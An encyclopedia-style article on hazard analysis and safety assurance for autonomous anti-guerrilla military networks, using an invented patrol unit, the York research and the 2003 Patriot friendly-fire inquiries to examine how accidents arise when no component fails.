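# Safety and assurance of autonomous anti-guerrilla systems of systems

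## What an anti-guerrilla system of systems is

An autonomous anti-guerrilla system of systems is a military network of unmanned vehicles, sensors, weapons and command software that finds and fights irregular forces among civilians. Its component systems come from different makers and can each work alone, but they exchange information and orders, often without a person in between. Safety engineers began studying these networks in the 2000s because they can kill the wrong people even when every part works as designed. For example, a drone may report a position correctly and a gun may hit it accurately, but civilians may have walked there in the minutes between the report and the shot.

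### Guerrilla warfare as a setting

Guerrillas are fighters who avoid open battle with a stronger army. They move in small groups, attack lightly defended convoys or outposts, and leave before help arrives. Many wear no uniform. Between attacks they live among civilians, who may feed and hide them out of sympathy or fear. From the air, a guerrilla carrying a rifle can look much like a farmer carrying a tool.

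A guerrilla mortar team that fires and runs is a target for a few minutes at most, so whoever sees it has to quickly tell someone who can shoot. The force hunting guerrillas may have to watch hundreds of square kilometres, most of it empty on any given day. Once a sensor detects someone, the hard part is often deciding whether that person is a fighter. A real guerrilla can escape while the force decides, so the pressure to act quickly conflicts with the need for care.

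Networks appeal to armies in anti-guerrilla operations because each vehicle or gun can sense and act only near itself. Securing a large region therefore takes several systems, which have to share information. Martin Hall-May and Tim Kelly, engineers at the University of York, reasoned this way when they described such a network in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security*, a conference volume edited by Górski (2006).

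### Systems of systems

The usual account of what makes such a collection a system of systems comes from *Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems* (Maier, 1998). Mark Maier, an engineer at The Aerospace Corporation in the United States, pointed out that if a system is any set of parts that together do something no part does alone, then a personal computer is a system of systems, because its disk drive and monitor are systems too. The term is useful only if it picks out things that engineers have to design differently, so Maier proposed two criteria for identifying them.

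Operational independence means that each component could still do useful work if the whole were taken apart. Managerial independence means that the components actually are run independently. Separate organisations buy them and continue to run them, at least partly for their own purposes, after they have joined the whole.

Writers often credit Maier with five criteria. SEBoK's *Systems of Systems (SoS)*, an entry in an online reference work for systems engineers, lists the same five as characteristics and treats the two kinds of independence as the deciding ones. The other three are geographic distribution, emergent behaviour (behaviour of the whole that no member shows alone) and evolutionary development, in which members join, leave and change while the whole is in service. All three fit an anti-guerrilla network well enough, but Maier argued expressly against using geography as a test.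 An air-defence network with one buyer and one commander poses much the same design problem on a single warship as it does spread over hundreds of square miles.

Air defence also shows how a system of systems differs from one large integrated system. A missile's motor, body and sensor are each complicated, but none is useful to a customer without the others. In an air-defence network, the radars, missile batteries and command centres can each keep fighting if the links between them fail, and so can an anti-aircraft gunner with binoculars. In Maier's account, the network would stop being a system of systems, however large it was, if one authority bought and ran all of it and removed the duplicate abilities that let its parts work alone.

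Those duplicate abilities cost money. Maier argues that a system of systems always costs more than a single system built for the same joint purpose, and people accept the expense because the components have other jobs, or because they want a system that still works when some components are missing. A more important problem for safety is that the components belong to different owners, so the designer of the whole controls little except the interfaces, which are the standards for messages and the procedures by which each member acts on them. An engineer who finds a danger in the whole may have no authority to change the component where it would be easiest to fix.

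Types of systems of systems differ in how much authority a central manager has over the members. Maier called a system of systems "directed" when it is centrally managed for a set purpose and its members normally subordinate themselves to that purpose, though they can still work alone. Most air-defence networks are directed, and an anti-guerrilla network under one commander would be too, at least formally. "Virtual" systems of systems, such as national economies, have neither a central manager nor an agreed purpose. Maier placed "collaborative" ones, such as the Internet, between these two types because their members cooperate more or less by choice. SEBoK now adds an "acknowledged" type, which has a designated manager but whose members keep their own funding and goals. Maier warned that a military network that spans several armed services probably has weaker central control across them than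 within each one. Builders who treat such a network as directed will depend on cooperation that the services do not reliably provide.

A swarm of identical drones fails the managerial test. One maker builds the drones, one unit buys and launches them, and they all run the same software. A drone that leaves the swarm may still fly, but no other owner has a use for it. Because every drone follows the same rules, an analyst can learn them from one drone and concentrate on what many copies do together. In a mixed network, the analyst has to learn how a gun, a drone and a ground sensor each work, and how each interprets messages from another maker's machines. Hall-May and Kelly accordingly included variety in their definition, which describes a large network of autonomous, dissimilar and often mobile members, each with its own purpose, that people nonetheless expect to work together. A swarm can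 be one member of such a network.

### Agents

An agent is any member of the network, human or machine, that perceives, decides and acts. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that affect one another, each with its own goals and only a partial view of the situation. A command agent is a software agent that assigns tasks or targets to other members.

Hall-May and Kelly borrowed the vocabulary from artificial intelligence research with some caution, because much of that research concerned programs that act only on information. In one study they cited, the example of a catastrophe was a software agent cancelling a meeting that its owner had meant to attend. Injury requires physical contact, which the agents in a system of systems can make because they have bodies or command things that do.

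Agents also influence one another without exchanging messages. Ants, for example, guide each other to food by leaving scent on the ground (Paunovski, Eleftherakis and Cowling, in Stepney, Polack and Welch, eds., *Proceedings of the 2008 Workshop on Complex Systems Modelling and Simulation*, 2008). On a battlefield, dust from a shell can blind a drone's camera, and a parked vehicle can divert civilian traffic onto another road, where a sensor then counts more engines than usual. An engineer who lists only the radio links between members will miss these effects.

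### The York research

Robert Alexander's first listed paper on the subject, written with Hall-May and Kelly and dated August 2004, is about how systems of systems fail. Their colleague Despotou joined them for a July 2005 workshop paper on testing safety rules by simulation. Alexander, Kelly and Dimitar Kazakov wrote the 2006 paper that contained the anti-guerrilla case study. Alexander finished a doctoral thesis on simulation and hazard analysis in September 2007, and the group kept publishing into the following decade.

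The work belonged to a British defence and aerospace research partnership on high-integrity real-time systems. Looking back in the volume edited by Stepney and colleagues, Alexander, Ruth Alexander-Bown and Kelly explained that armed forces and air traffic control were joining their systems into ever larger ones, and that the established methods for finding hazards did not work well on these. They gave the example of a reconnaissance aircraft that mistakes a civilian car for an enemy tank. Nobody can tell what will happen to the car by studying the aircraft alone, because that depends on what else is in the network, the procedures in force, the timing of other patrols, and even whether the people involved are tense or expect a ceasefire.

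*System of systems hazard analysis using simulation and machine learning* (Alexander, Kazakov and Kelly, 2006) describes its military case study as a unit on anti-guerrilla operations. The unit contained unmanned aircraft, unmanned self-propelled guns, and transport helicopters carrying infantry. The aircraft flew fixed search paths and added what they found to a picture that the whole unit shared. The guns fired at the enemy positions in that picture until the aircraft reported that those positions were weak enough, and then the helicopters flew in to take the ground.

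Hall-May and Kelly worked with a very similar unit, in which a "theatre command" agent held the shared picture. They modelled a whole mission as a sequence of messages, from the user's order to start to the report that the mission is complete. The artillery requests targets from theatre command, receives a position and fires, with no step in which a person approves the shot. They wanted to show how to derive safety rules from such a model, so the omission doesn't prove that they thought approval unnecessary. But it does show how easily engineers can leave out the approving human when they draw a network as an exchange of data.

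The York model leaves out a great deal of guerrilla warfare. In the scenario of Alexander and colleagues, the enemy stayed in fixed positions. The five kinds of accident they listed all struck the unit's own aircraft: collisions between helicopters, between drones, or between a helicopter and a drone, friendly shells hitting a landed helicopter, and enemy fire hitting a helicopter. None had civilian victims. These omissions were reasonable for a first trial of an analysis method, which needs a case small enough to check by hand. But fleeting targets and the presence of civilians make guerrilla warfare difficult, so results from a model that lacks both apply to it only in part.

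### The example unit

The worked examples from here on use a second imaginary unit, different from York's and not modelled on any real formation. It patrols a valley 20 kilometres long with two villages, a market road and perhaps forty guerrillas. The unit has two surveillance drones, Scout 1 and Scout 2, one armed drone, one armed ground vehicle, a field of ground sensors that detect footsteps and engines, and an artillery battery behind the next ridge, which has no view of its targets. Two command agents run the daily work. The search agent looks for the enemy, and the strike agent handles the weapons. One human commander is in charge of the whole unit.

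| Member | Reports to | Takes orders from | Part in opening fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human commander | Headquarters outside the valley | Headquarters | Approves or refuses each target, and can stop any attack |
| Search agent | Commander and strike agent | Commander | Proposes targets, but may not order fire |
| Strike agent | Commander | Commander | Chooses the weapon and orders fire on an approved target |
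| Scout 1 and Scout 2 | Search agent | Search agent | None |
| Ground sensors | Search agent | Nobody | None |
| Armed drone | Search agent (images), strike agent (position, ammunition) | Strike agent | Fires on the strike agent's order |
| Armed ground vehicle | Search agent (images), strike agent (position, ammunition) | Strike agent | Fires on the strike agent's order |
| Artillery battery | Strike agent | Strike agent | Fires on the strike agent's order |

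Information about people in the valley flows to the search agent, which merges it into a picture and sends copies to the strike agent and the commander. Permission to fire moves in the opposite direction, starting with the commander, who approves a target. The strike agent then turns the approval into an order, and a weapon fires.

On an ordinary night, the ground sensors might detect several people on foot near the river at 02:10. The search agent sends Scout 1, whose camera shows six figures carrying long objects, and at 02:19 the agent proposes them as a target. The commander looks at the images and approves the strike at 02:22. The armed drone is 15 minutes away, so the strike agent assigns the strike to the battery, and the first shells land at 02:25. Every member has done what its designers intended, but the shells may not have landed on six guerrillas. The long objects may not have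 been weapons, the six may have moved by 02:25, and other people may have come down to the river in the meantime.

The unit's components deliberately have different owners. An air force squadron owns the scouts and also uses them to watch a border. The battery belongs to a brigade and fires for other units on other days. The patrol owns the ground vehicle, the armed drone and the sensors, but three companies built them, and each company updates its software on its own schedule. The unit therefore meets both of Maier's criteria, though not by a wide margin. A ground sensor on its own is still useful as an alarm, but the strike agent is of very little use without weapons.

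The example unit deliberately departs from the York design in two ways. First, the commander's approval is an explicit step, because much of the argument about autonomous weapons is about what such approval is worth. Second, the unit has two command agents, each with its own copy of the shared picture, and the copies can differ. York had a single theatre command with a single shared picture.

### Accident, hazard, risk and safety case

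An accident is an unintended event that kills or injures people or causes other specified harm. Harm that the force intends to do to an enemy is not an accident, so safety covers only unintended harm. A safety engineer asks whether the unit harms people it did not intend to harm, and leaves lawyers and commanders to decide whether it should be fighting.

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to an accident. In the example unit, one hazard is that the strike agent holds a valid approval to strike a spot that civilians have since entered. The civilians may leave before the shells arrive, but if they stay, the accident happens without any further failure. Engineers work with hazards because there are too many possible accidents, with too many causes, to deal with one at a time, and a well-chosen hazard covers many of them. The boundaries between hazards are partly a matter of convenience.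 Rae and Alexander (2011), in *Is the "System of Systems" a Useful Concept for Hazard Analysis?*, pointed out that the profession has no universally agreed definition of "hazard" and that no fixed procedure will produce the complete set of hazards for a given system.

Risk combines how likely a hazard is with how bad its consequences would be. One common measure is the expected number of deaths. Suppose, with invented figures, that civilians enter an approved spot on one mission in 1,000, that the shells arrive before they leave on one such occasion in 10, and that two people then die on average. The expected loss from this hazard is

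1/1,000 × 1/10 × 2 = 0.0002 deaths per mission,

or one death in 5,000 missions. Adding up the figures for all the hazards gives the risk of the whole system, provided that the same deaths do not appear under two headings. The multiplication is easy. Finding a defensible value for the first number is much harder, since it depends on how the people of the valley behave at night, and a hazard that nobody has thought of contributes nothing to the sum.

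A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. An independent assessor reads it and decides whether the system may enter service. As Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly stressed in the volume edited by Stepney and colleagues, it is an informal argument that aims at adequate confidence, and no standard expects a formal proof of the whole. The setting matters as much as the use, because showing that the example unit is safe in an empty desert would do little to show that the same machines are safe in a valley with two villages.

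### How close fielded systems come

Parts of this design have existed for some time. The NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan shared information through the Afghan Mission Network, a system of systems used in a counter-guerrilla war. *Re-framing "The AMN"* (Ki-Aries, Faily and colleagues, 2017) models the network as a system of systems. It connected headquarters and their data, but people still made the decisions.

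Crews had flown armed drones remotely over Afghanistan since 2001, before that network existed. The more recent push for large numbers of autonomous machines has mostly been meant for a different kind of war. In August 2023 the US Department of Defense announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of inexpensive autonomous systems within two years, with China's forces in mind. This was a target for the number of machines, and it doesn't show how far they would direct one another. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that it had used only drones and ground robots to take a Russian position and capture its soldiers, without sending infantry. The hardware was close to that of the example unit, but remote operators guided the machines, so there was no equivalent of either of the two command agents. The opponents were also regular soldiers in a known position.

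## Accidents and hazards of the whole network

### Hazards that belong to no single member

An aircraft whose engine stops may crash whether or not it belongs to a network. Engineers have long known how to look for such hazards. They study the engine, estimate how often it will stop, and fit a spare or teach the pilot to glide. Alexander, Alexander-Bown and Kelly, in the volume edited by Stepney and colleagues, set these hazards aside to concentrate on those that existing methods handle badly. They defined a system-of-systems hazard as a condition of a configuration of the network, physical or otherwise, that can lead to an accident. A configuration is a particular set of members, linked in a particular way and working under particular procedures.

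This definition is adapted from a British defence standard's definition of an ordinary hazard, but it omits the standard's mention that a hazard often follows from some initiating event. A network can therefore be in a hazardous condition even though its members have only done their ordinary work.

Suppose Scout 1 makes the mistake described in the York paper and takes a civilian car on the market road for an enemy tank. What happens to the car depends partly on which other members are available. If the armed drone takes the job, it films the road as it approaches, and the images may reveal a family car in time. The artillery battery can't see its targets, so it can't correct the error. The outcome also depends on procedure. If two sensors must agree, Scout 2 comes for a second look. If one clear image is enough, Scout 1's report goes straight to the commander for approval.

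Timing alone can decide the outcome. If Scout 2 passes over the road at ten past every hour, a mistake made at 14:05 lasts five minutes and one made at 14:15 lasts 55. The commander's state of mind also matters. A commander who lost a convoy on that road last week may approve in seconds what another would query. The same error by the same camera can therefore end as a deleted entry or as several deaths, so an analyst needs other numbers besides the camera's error rate, however well its maker has measured it.

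A medical example in the same paper shows why hazards of the whole are harder to control. It involves hypothetical artificial blood platelets, tiny devices that help a wound clot. A platelet that strays into the wrong tissue could in principle detect this and destroy itself. But an oversized clot is a state of many platelets together, so only something with a view of all of them could notice it. Engineers can argue fairly easily that they have dealt with the stray platelet, but would struggle to argue the same about the clot. Likewise, the armed drone in the example unit can check its own fuel, but no member of the unit checks whether the approvals, the scouts' schedule and the battery's queue fit together.

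### An accident in which nothing fails

The sequence below, with invented times, shows how the example unit could kill civilians on a market evening while every member behaves normally. The York researchers thought this kind of accident was possible in a complex network.

| Time | Event | Why nobody would call it a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 20:40 | Scout 2 films four men setting up a mortar beside a culvert on the market road | The men are guerrillas and the images are clear |
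| 20:42 | The search agent proposes the culvert as a target | Proposing targets is its job |
| 20:44 | The commander approves the strike, and the approval lasts 15 minutes | The unit's rules set that limit |
| 20:44 | The strike agent assigns the battery, which can fire at 20:53 | The armed drone is rearming, the ground vehicle is out of range, and the battery is firing for another unit until then |
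| 20:45 | The search agent sends Scout 2 to a new detection in the north | Scouts go wherever something is still unidentified |
| 20:48 | The men lay stones across the road and leave | They are not members of the unit |
| 20:51 | A minibus from the market stops, and its passengers get out to move the stones | The sensors correctly report an engine and footsteps, both common there |
| 20:53 | The shells land on the culvert | They hit the position in the order, within the 15 minutes |

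The hazard existed from 20:45, six minutes before the minibus arrived, because the unit held a live approval to shell a place that none of its cameras was watching. Every member would pass a test against its own specification, since no single member created this condition. The commander gave the approval, Scout 2 left because of the search agent's priorities, and a brigade outside the unit caused the delay.

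It is fair to say the design failed, since the unit had no rule requiring a fresh look before firing. But every member behaved as intended, so an analyst who starts from a list of possible deviations, such as lost messages or misread images, will find none of them here. The sequence also requires a busy battery, a shortage of scouts and a market evening to coincide, which might not happen for months. Safety engineers worry most about hazards of this kind, which are too rare to show up in trials but still happen often enough to kill people.

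A small calculation shows where the danger comes from. If vehicles stop at the culvert at random, at an average rate of r per minute, the chance that at least one stops within t minutes is

1 − e^(−rt).

The shells land at the culvert five minutes after the guerrillas leave. Suppose that on an ordinary evening one vehicle stops there every 100 minutes on average. The chance that at least one stops during those five minutes is then 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5 per cent. With stones across the road every vehicle has to stop, and if one comes along every ten minutes the chance rises to 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 per cent. The calculation uses no component failure rates. The guerrillas both made the culvert a target and made civilians stop there, so an analyst who treated the two as unrelated would understate the danger about eightfold.

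Something similar may have happened on 3 July 1988, when the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although it was climbing. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) recounts a reconstruction by the naval officer Kristen Ann Dotterway. The ship's combat system had given the airliner one track number, then automatically replaced it with a number entered by another American ship. The system gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier far away. When the Vincennes crew asked about the old number, they may have received accurate data about the wrong aircraft. The crew may instead have misread falling range figures as altitude.

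### Rival accounts of the cause

The traditional account treats an accident as a chain of failures, each directly causing the next. An investigator following this account at the culvert would work backwards from the shells, looking for a part that failed or a person who broke a rule. Finding neither, the investigator might well stop at the commander, the only human in the unit's chain of decisions, who approved the strike without asking whether anyone would keep watching.

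McCarthy's MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (2013), summarises objections to such chains raised by its supervisor, Nancy Leveson. Chain analysis equates reliability with safety, tends to end once it reaches an operator to blame, and supports risk calculations that treat the starting events as independent, which the stones at the culvert were not. Chains still work well for analysing a stopped engine, and they yield failure rates, which an engineer can defend to an assessor more easily than a judgement about how a whole network behaves.

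The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have accidents however well people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, which means that many things happen at once and affect one another in ways that nobody foresees. They are also tightly coupled, so each event leads to the next before anyone can step in. As Ding explains the argument, tight coupling calls for central control because a small mishap can spread immediately. But complexity requires people on the spot who understand the details to make decisions, and an organisation can't fully have both central control and local decision-making.

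Only half of this applies to the culvert strike. The battery's queue and the scout's schedule interacted in a way nobody had planned for, but the coupling was loose. The shells landed nine minutes after the approval, which was long enough for anyone who saw the minibus to cancel. Tighter coupling would have made this strike safer. If the battery had fired as quickly as it did on the night at the river, three minutes after the approval, the shells would have landed at 20:47, when the mortar team was still there.

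Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers. They credited the habits of these high-reliability organisations, which defer to whoever knows most, study their own failures, and shift authority up or down as the situation demands. At the culvert, a researcher of this school would ask whether anyone in the unit knew that the road fills up on market evenings, whether that person could halt a strike, and what the unit had learned from earlier near misses. These questions are useful, but only one human in the example unit could have such habits. Ding adds that much of the evidence comes from operations such as non-combat flying, where nothing competed with safety. A unit hunting guerrillas always has an aim that competes with safety.

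Leveson's STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Process) treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts list the constraints that must hold for the system to stay safe, then ask who was supposed to enforce each one. In McCarthy's summary, a controller, human or machine, needs a goal, a way to act, feedback about what is happening, and a model of the process it controls. Control can break down when a controller doesn't take a necessary action, takes it too early, too late or too briefly, or takes an unsafe action, or when others don't carry the action out.

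For the culvert, the constraint might be that a weapon may fire only at a place observed in the past two minutes. The commander could have enforced it but received no images after 20:45. The strike agent could have held fire but had no instruction to check. The search agent could have kept Scout 2 in place, but it received no warning that the shells would be late because the strike agent reports only to the commander. This analysis is more useful than the other accounts so far because it identifies a missing constraint and a missing message, both of which engineers can supply. However, almost any accident looks like inadequate control afterwards, so a harder test is whether analysts can find the missing constraint beforehand.

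Ding examines a much earlier stage, when officials order military software and contractors write it. The US military has usually followed a "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, the contractor designs, builds and tests in that order, and users give feedback near the end, when changes cost too much. In Ding's view, this leads to confusing screens, dangers that go undiscovered because nobody knows how soldiers will use the system, and other dangers that remain after testers have found them.

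In the Vincennes case, Matt Jaffe, a contractor's engineer who had served on ships with similar equipment in the Vietnam War, pressed for a display showing whether an aircraft's altitude was rising or falling. The managers refused, partly for respectable reasons such as lack of screen space, so operators had to compare successive readings themselves during combat.

In another case, during the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence system failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. The software's timing became less precise the longer it ran. Specialists knew this and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it. In the culvert case, an analyst using Ding's approach would ask who wrote the requirement that a scout leave once the commander has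 approved its target, and whether anyone who had led such a patrol read that requirement before the company built the search agent.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a crewed control station, and missile launchers. It isn't an anti-guerrilla weapon, and people took part in the firing decisions. But software classified the targets, the batteries depended on links to other units, and several official inquiries examined what happened, so the incidents are a better test of the rival accounts than an invented example.

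The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes the first. At 02:48 local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq had just begun its descent to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on its screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was heading straight for the battery. The battery's equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, a standard radio signal that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. It fired in self-defence, as its rules allowed, and the missile killed both airmen.

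The British inquiry found eight contributory factors. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The Patriot computer identified anti-radiation missiles by very broad criteria, based on types from around the world, and a descending Tornado met them. The rules of engagement did too little to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. The crew's training had emphasised speed and trust in the system and barely covered false alarms. The battery's communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery, and it lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF. The remaining factors were IFF procedures, misleading instructions to aircrew, and flight routes planned without regard to the Patriots' positions.

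Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and hit it with a missile, but nobody was hurt. Then on 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 on a bombing run near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, as CBS News reported. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The military investigation, which appeared more than 20 months later, attributed the loss to operators at two Patriot batteries (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

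In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, counts two friendly-fire cases in 11 engagements by American Patriot units, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three in 12, or 25 per cent. Ding's extra case appears to be the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot never fired.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 missions, more than 4,000 for each of those missiles. With about 60 Patriot units watching, there may have been millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft. If there were three million (a hypothetical figure) and one in a million led to a shot, the expected number of shots at friendly aircraft would be three. A classifier that is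 almost perfect in testing can therefore still kill friendly crews, because almost all the aircraft and missiles it classifies are friendly.

The board also warned that the available data were often too limited to establish the exact causes, but it identified three shortfalls. The encrypted IFF mode had performed very poorly, as it had in earlier exercises. Air-defence systems shared far less information than people assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The largely automatic operation was better suited to a heavy missile attack than to airspace with many friendly aircraft.

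### How the accounts fare against Patriot

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, a US military news story, reports that US Central Command found that a transponder failure led the Patriot system to misidentify the Tornado. The British inquiry agreed that an answer to the encrypted challenge would have prevented the launch, but none of the other seven factors it listed was a broken part. Describing this part of the accident as a chain of failures is accurate and points to a useful repair, a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. If the Air Force had made only that repair, a landing aircraft could still have matched the computer's description of an enemy missile.

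Perrow's theory fits the F/A-18 case best. Ding describes how Patriot radars close together, following the same aircraft, could generate the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. If this is what happened, two properly working radars jointly produced a false target. The evidence is not strong, however, because one of the sources is an analysis by the physicist Theodore Postol, who called it an informed guess. The Tornado case goes against Perrow's theory because people had foreseen the problem. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that the system misclassified targets. Software upgrades didn't fully correct this, and crew training didn't include the test findings.

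Ding doubts that better training, which the high-reliability school would suggest, was the answer, because even an experienced crew would have had very little time and information with which to overrule the computer. The British evidence supports the school more than Ding allows. The Ministry of Defence judged that if the crew had delayed firing, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A crew with practice in handling false alarms might have waited. The British inquiry called the crew fully trained, while a US Army inquiry that Hawley quotes judged the system too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". These findings are compatible if the crew had met a standard that was too low.

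STAMP shows how the network divided authority. An air operations centre in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defence, but a land commander in Kuwait held operational command of the Patriot batteries. The lowest headquarters with command over both was in Qatar. McCarthy derives several constraints, including that air and ground forces must coordinate all friendly activity, that it must be possible to call off a missile already launched at a friendly aircraft, and that there must be a second means of identification in case the first fails. The isolated battery had no second means, and nobody had made sure it had one before it went into action.

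McCarthy also lists a friendly aircraft within missile range as a hazard, then concedes that removing this hazard would mean giving up the mission. The example unit has the same problem with civilians in the valley. The thesis is based largely on the two published official summaries, so its contribution is to organise known facts, and it can't show that STAMP would have found these gaps before the war.

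Ding best explains why the known IFF problem had never been properly fixed, which had puzzled the Defense Science Board. The contractor, Raytheon, had won a contract to modernise the Patriot software in 1985 and followed the waterfall model. By the time users could evaluate the result, changing the basic design was too hard. This explains why known dangers persisted, but not why a battery went to war without its radio equipment or why planners sent aircraft past it. Hawley, on whose work Ding relies, holds trainers and commanders responsible as well as designers. In Hawley's account, the army moved gradually over 25 years from operating a weapon by hand to supervising an automatic one, without changing its training to match.

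STAMP therefore covers more of what the inquiries found than any of the other four accounts, including the broken transponder, the missing codes and the divided command. Ding's account better explains why some of those problems persisted. Both are more useful than Perrow's to an engineer assessing a network before it enters service. Perrow may be right that accidents will happen, but his account gives little help in finding what could cause the next one.

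More than two decades later, warships still make the same kind of error. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both pilots ejected safely, as Fabey reported in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. US Central Command called it an apparent case of friendly fire that day. These reports establish who fired, but they contain too little evidence to favour any of the five accounts.

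### Whether networks need their own hazard analysis

The Patriot inquiries found familiar faults in equipment, training and planning, which may raise doubts about whether "system-of-systems hazard" names anything new. Some researchers have argued that every safety analysis should take account of people and organisations, and that so-called systems of systems gain nothing from separate methods. Rae and Alexander thought these critics were right to question the usual line between large integrated systems and true systems of systems. But they also found that existing techniques, including those designed for people and organisations, are unreliable at finding certain types of hazard in some circumstances. Their view partly revised the York definition, which Alexander had helped to write.

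They hold that these circumstances occur in only some of the networks that people call systems of systems. Knowing that a network belongs to the category therefore does little to help an analyst choose a method. The example unit, which meets Maier's criteria, contains hazards of both kinds. Ordinary analysis of the armed drone will find the hazard of an engine failure over a village. A collision between the two scouts involves two members, but it is also easy to find, because the unit's nine members, including the commander, form only 36 pairs, which a small team can check by hand.

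The culvert accident is much harder to find because it depends on what the commander, both command agents, Scout 2 and the battery do, and on the order and timing of their actions. If each of the nine members can be in five relevant conditions, the unit can be in 5⁹, or nearly two million, combinations of conditions. Nobody can review that many by hand, and most are harmless.

Divided ownership adds to the difficulty. The squadron that owns the scouts and the brigade that owns the battery could each analyse their own equipment thoroughly, and neither study would include the culvert accident. Rae and Alexander expected their distinction to help organisations with several interacting equipment programmes decide where to focus their effort. For the example unit, that might mean leaving analysis of the drone's engine to its maker and paying for a joint study of how approvals, schedules and firing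 delays combine.

Rae and Alexander still recommended investing cautiously in new techniques. Each technique takes money and expert time, and they warned that applying such techniques broadly, without knowing where they work best, would be counterproductive. Analysts who spend months modelling the whole unit may neglect a single component, such as an engine. They therefore wanted a strong focus on measuring the benefits of new methods and the resources they use. One way would be to give the same network to two teams, one using established techniques and the other using the new method, and compare the hours each team spent and the number of credible hazards that only that team found.

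## When agents hold different pictures of the situation

In the last eight minutes before the culvert strike, the search agent knew that no camera was watching the road and the strike agent knew that shells would land there at 20:53, but neither knew both facts. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, call this distributed knowledge, because someone who combined what the agents knew would have seen the danger.

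### What counts as a divergence

A mental model is whatever an agent takes to be true of the world, the other agents and the rules in force. For a machine, it need be no more than the stored values on which it acts. Let x be some fact about the situation, such as the position of a truck, and let b_i(t) and b_j(t) be the values that agents i and j give to x at time t. Their mental models diverge on x at time t when

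b_i(t) ≠ b_j(t), and the safety of what i and j are doing together depends on x.

Small differences in a measured quantity are harmless, so the first condition becomes |b_i(t) − b_j(t)| > d, where d is the largest difference at which the joint action is still safe. An agent with no information about x holds the value "unknown", which counts as different from any definite value. The second condition keeps the list of divergences manageable. It doesn't matter if the two scouts disagree about the air temperature, but if they disagree about which of them has the lower altitude band, they may collide.

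When two agents hold different definite values, at least one of them is wrong, so comparing the values will reveal that there is an error. Comparison cannot detect an error that both agents share, because b_i(t) = b_j(t) even though both differ from the true value.

A sensor fault is a deviation inside one agent, but its effects depend on the rest of the network. Suppose a fault in Scout 1's camera makes a bus look like an army lorry. If Scout 2 sees a bus, the two scouts' pictures diverge, but if every other member copies Scout 1's label, the whole unit shares the error. Pictures can also diverge when every sensor works correctly, as in most of the examples below.

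How long a divergence lasts also depends on its subject. Beliefs about the state of the world, such as where people are, go out of date in seconds, but new reports correct them quickly if they keep coming. Disagreement about an object's identity can survive any number of new reports, because each agent fits the new images to the label it already has. Two agents may disagree for months about the rules in force, such as whether the market road is closed to fire on Thursdays, without noticing until a decision depends on it. Agents can also be wrong about what another agent knows or intends. If a commander wrongly assumes that a scout will keep watching a target, the scout's images won't reveal the mistake until they stop coming.

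### How the pictures come apart

Delay is the simplest mechanism. At 14:10:00 Scout 2 films a truck carrying a mortar across a bridge at 15 metres per second, about 54 km/h. The search agent follows it on live video, but the strike agent's copy of the picture arrives 40 seconds late. By then the truck is

15 m/s × 40 s = 600 m

beyond the bridge, where the strike agent still places it. If the attack can tolerate an error of 50 metres, the two copies were already too far apart after 3.3 seconds.

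The wrong position can then lead to a wrong identification. If other vehicles are following the truck at the same speed, 200 metres apart, the third one behind it is now on the bridge. An armed drone with orders to hit the truck on the bridge will find that vehicle there and could mistake it for the truck. A time stamp on the report would help the drone work out how far the truck may have gone. The drone could also estimate the truck's current position from its last known speed, but the estimate will be right only if the driver has not turned or stopped.

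A lost message can do more damage than a late one. Suppose the commander approves a strike on a farm building at 03:00 and cancels it at 03:04, after seeing a child in the yard. The cancellation goes to both command agents, but a ridge blocks the link to the strike agent. The search agent deletes the target and sends Scout 1 elsewhere. The strike agent still holds a valid approval, and at 03:06 it orders the battery to fire. If neither agent had received the cancellation, Scout 1 would have stayed, and the commander might have seen from its images that something was wrong. If only the search agent had missed the cancellation, there would have been no harm, because Scout 1 would have kept watching a building that nobody meant to attack.

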